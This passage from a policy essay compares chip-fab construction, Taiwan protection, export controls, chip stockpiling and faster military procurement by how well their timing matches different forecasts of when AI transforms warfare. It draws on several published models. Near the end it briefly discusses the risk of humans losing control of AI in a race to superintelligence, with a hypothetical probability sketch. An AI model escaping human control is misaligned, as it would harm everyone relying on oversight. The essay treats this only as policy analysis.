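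A two-year construction delay would lower the stricter score as much as China catching up two years sooner, because either one removes two of the five years in which the fab gives a lead. If both happened, only one year would be left, and the scores would fall to 5, 7 and 4 percent.

The possible gains vary more between forecasters. Building two years faster adds 30 points for the early forecaster, 12.5 for the middle one and 5 for the late one. Delaying China by two years adds 1.5, 4 and 7 points respectively. The early forecaster should therefore put political effort into permits, visas and power connections, while the late forecaster has slightly more to gain from controls on chipmaking machines.

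### Five policies compared

The table below compares the fab with other policies by the same method. Each score is the chance that AI changes warfare while the policy is working. The dates assume a decision in early 2027 and use the lead times given earlier. The stockpile consists of AI chips, which go out of date in about four years.

| Policy | Works from | Works until | Early | Middle | Late |
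|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a fab | 2031 | 2036 | 25% | 35% | 20% |
| Protecting Taiwan | 2027 | 2036 | 85% | 60% | 30% |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | 2029 | 2036 | 55% | 48% | 25% |
| Stockpiling AI chips | 2028 | 2032 | 50% | 26% | 12% |
| Faster military purchasing | 2029 | No end date | 70% | 88% | 95% |

These scores measure timing, not the size of the benefit, so a stockpile of a thousand chips would score the same as one of a million. Still, a new fab is the only one of the five that scores higher under middle timelines than under short or long ones.

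**Protecting Taiwan** is worth most if powerful AI arrives early, because Taiwan's fabs already supply most of the world's leading-edge chips. A Chinese attack may also come before powerful AI does. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China could attack for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes powerful AI seriously. The post reports that users of the prediction market Manifold gave a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030, though its author considers the first figure a bit high.

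Losing Taiwan in a war would also slow AI down for everyone. The post cites an estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. If a war delayed AI's military effects by two years and changed nothing else, the early forecaster's score for a new fab would rise from 25 to 45 percent. A fab that looks too late in peacetime could therefore be ready in time if there were a war.

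That doesn't settle how far to go in protecting Taiwan. The think tank Defense Priorities argues that neither the fear of China capturing the chip industry nor the industry's value as a deterrent justifies explicitly promising to defend the island or risking a great-power war.

**Export controls** are also worth more under early timelines if they cover finished chips. Controls on machines take about five years to work, so tighter ones would start to help in 2032 and score only 20, 28 and 16 percent. They could also delay China in catching up, which matters most to the late forecaster, but they might speed it up instead. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

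The value of **stockpiling** depends most on AI coming soon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile, and anyone who expects AI to come late would have to replace the whole stock several times before it was needed. The value of stockpiling older chips for existing weapons hardly depends on AI.

**Faster military purchasing** scores highest on middle and late timelines because it remains useful after China catches up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists slow procurement among the main reasons sceptics give for doubting that AI will transform the world quickly. Faster purchasing would bring the military effect date forward, which would change the value of the other policies. If that date came two years sooner in every case, the new fab's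 scores would fall from 25, 35 and 20 percent to 16.5, 25 and 19 percent, because AI would more often change warfare before the fab opened. Existing fabs would gain slightly. A government that speeds up military purchasing therefore has more reason to protect its existing chip supply and less reason to wait for a new fab.

### How published models treat the same choice

We found no published model that combines all three dates. ICLE's model of export controls comes closest. It compares the date of transformative AI with the date when China can make its own advanced chips, which is enough to assess a policy that works quickly. A model of a new fab must also include the fab's opening date, or it would wrongly suggest that the shortest timelines always favour building.

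Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman offer a broader scheme in an essay that Kritik Bakış republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They describe eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a while, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the best models.

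Their advice on export controls differs greatly between these worlds. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them. If AI levels off and copying is easy, controls help less and might hinder the spread of American systems abroad. They suggest choosing the most likely world, testing each policy against it, and then hedging against the worst worlds, while considering which policies a government can reverse.

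Fabs are hard to reverse, which counts against building them. An official can change an export rule in weeks, but a fab takes years to build and can't easily be converted to another use. However, the eight worlds don't specify dates. Superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2040 fall into the same category, although a fab that opens at the start of 2031 would be up to three years late for the first and at least nine years early for the second.

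*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a method much more like the calculation above. It compares how much efforts to make AI go well would achieve if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates the probability of each date from "leverage", the good that an effort would do if that date is right. The values of 0.5, 1 and 0.3 used for the fab are a crude kind of leverage.

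Forethought also finds the highest value on a middle timeline. It estimates that if people keep control of AI, the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and 55 to 90 percent more than on the 2045 one. Its reasons are that extreme concentration of power is more likely on short timelines and that authoritarian governments have more influence on long ones. Neither reason involves fabs. Forethought calls this a rough research note, so it is a useful parallel but weak support for any particular number.

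*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) models the insurance value of a fab but leaves out AI. In the model, chipmakers advance one node at a time and decide where to build before they know whether trade will break down. If it does, they can sell only in places where they have fabs. When trade is safe, subsidies are a poor deal for a single country because its taxpayers pay while customers everywhere benefit. As the risk of a trade breakdown rises, more of the benefit stays in that country.

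Miao calculates that with a 35 percent risk of disruption, the best investment subsidy for the United States would be 25 percent, the same rate as the CHIPS Act tax credit, and that it would raise American welfare by 6 percent. Only 15 percent of that gain comes from faster innovation, so most of it is insurance against disruption. This suggests the value of 0.3 should depend on the danger to Taiwan. If it were 0.6, the fab's scores would be 64, 71.5 and 67, and the late forecaster would value it more than the early one.

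In other models, policy itself can change the catch-up date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model in which export controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones let it keep evading them. Miao finds that the CHIPS Act's limits on investment in China carry a similar danger, because they can help Chinese chipmakers catch up by reserving their home market for them during a disruption. Yea (2024), in *Export Controls Game*, also includes retaliation, since China has answered American controls with its own limits on essential raw materials.

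### What the scores leave out

Cost is the most obvious omission. If a fab costs $25 billion and has a 35 percent chance of opening in time, the military advantage from opening in time must be worth at least $71 billion to justify the cost on military grounds alone. For the early forecaster, the advantage must be worth at least $100 billion, and for the late forecaster, $125 billion. A government that pays only part of the cost needs a proportionally smaller benefit, but it should count only the benefit from fabs that companies wouldn't have built without its money.

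Export controls have costs too. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of chip sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Chinese companies would gain only about $9 billion, less than companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan or Japan. Existing controls are far narrower, and Long argues for keeping them to a minimum.

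The second omission is the risk of provoking China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that new American fabs could give China a reason to act before the fabs open. They expect the United States to depend on Taiwan's chips until at least 2030. Cutting off the supply would badly hurt American AI while that dependence lasts, but would hurt it less once the new fabs can replace Taiwan's chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also stress that China's aims for Taiwan are mainly political and that its leaders may not believe powerful AI is close.

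One extra fab would probably make little difference to that decision, though a large building programme might. Even a small increase in the risk of a blockade would matter. Bloomberg estimates that a year-long blockade would cost the world $5.9 trillion. On that estimate, raising its probability by half a percentage point would add an expected loss of about $30 billion, as much as an expensive fab costs. The danger would also be greatest before 2031, too early for the new fab to help.

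An arms race could reduce the value of the fab even without a war. If American building led China to spend more and catch up in 2034 instead of 2036, the middle forecaster's score would fall from 35 to 21 percent. *GPS-Bench* (2026) offers weak evidence for such a race. In its simulation, AI models played 13 parties to the 2022 export controls, including governments, chipmakers and AI companies. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which united the American and Chinese sides, and paid for two rival sets of chip factories. The models may have just repeated what they learned from years of news about this rivalry.

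Finally, the scores are based on the assumption that whoever has the chips controls the AI that runs on them. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could end with neither country in control, because each would have a reason to cut corners on safety. Forethought expects this risk to be higher on short timelines, when AI is likely to improve faster and people have less time to react.

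Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 20 percent if it arrives before 2031, 10 percent if it arrives between 2031 and 2036, and 5 percent if it arrives later, and that a fab is worthless if control is lost. The tied scores of 59.5 would fall to about 51 for the early forecaster and 53 for the middle one. If more chips make an uncontrolled AI more powerful, or lead a rival to take more risks, the fab's value when control is lost would be negative, and the early forecaster's score would fall the most.
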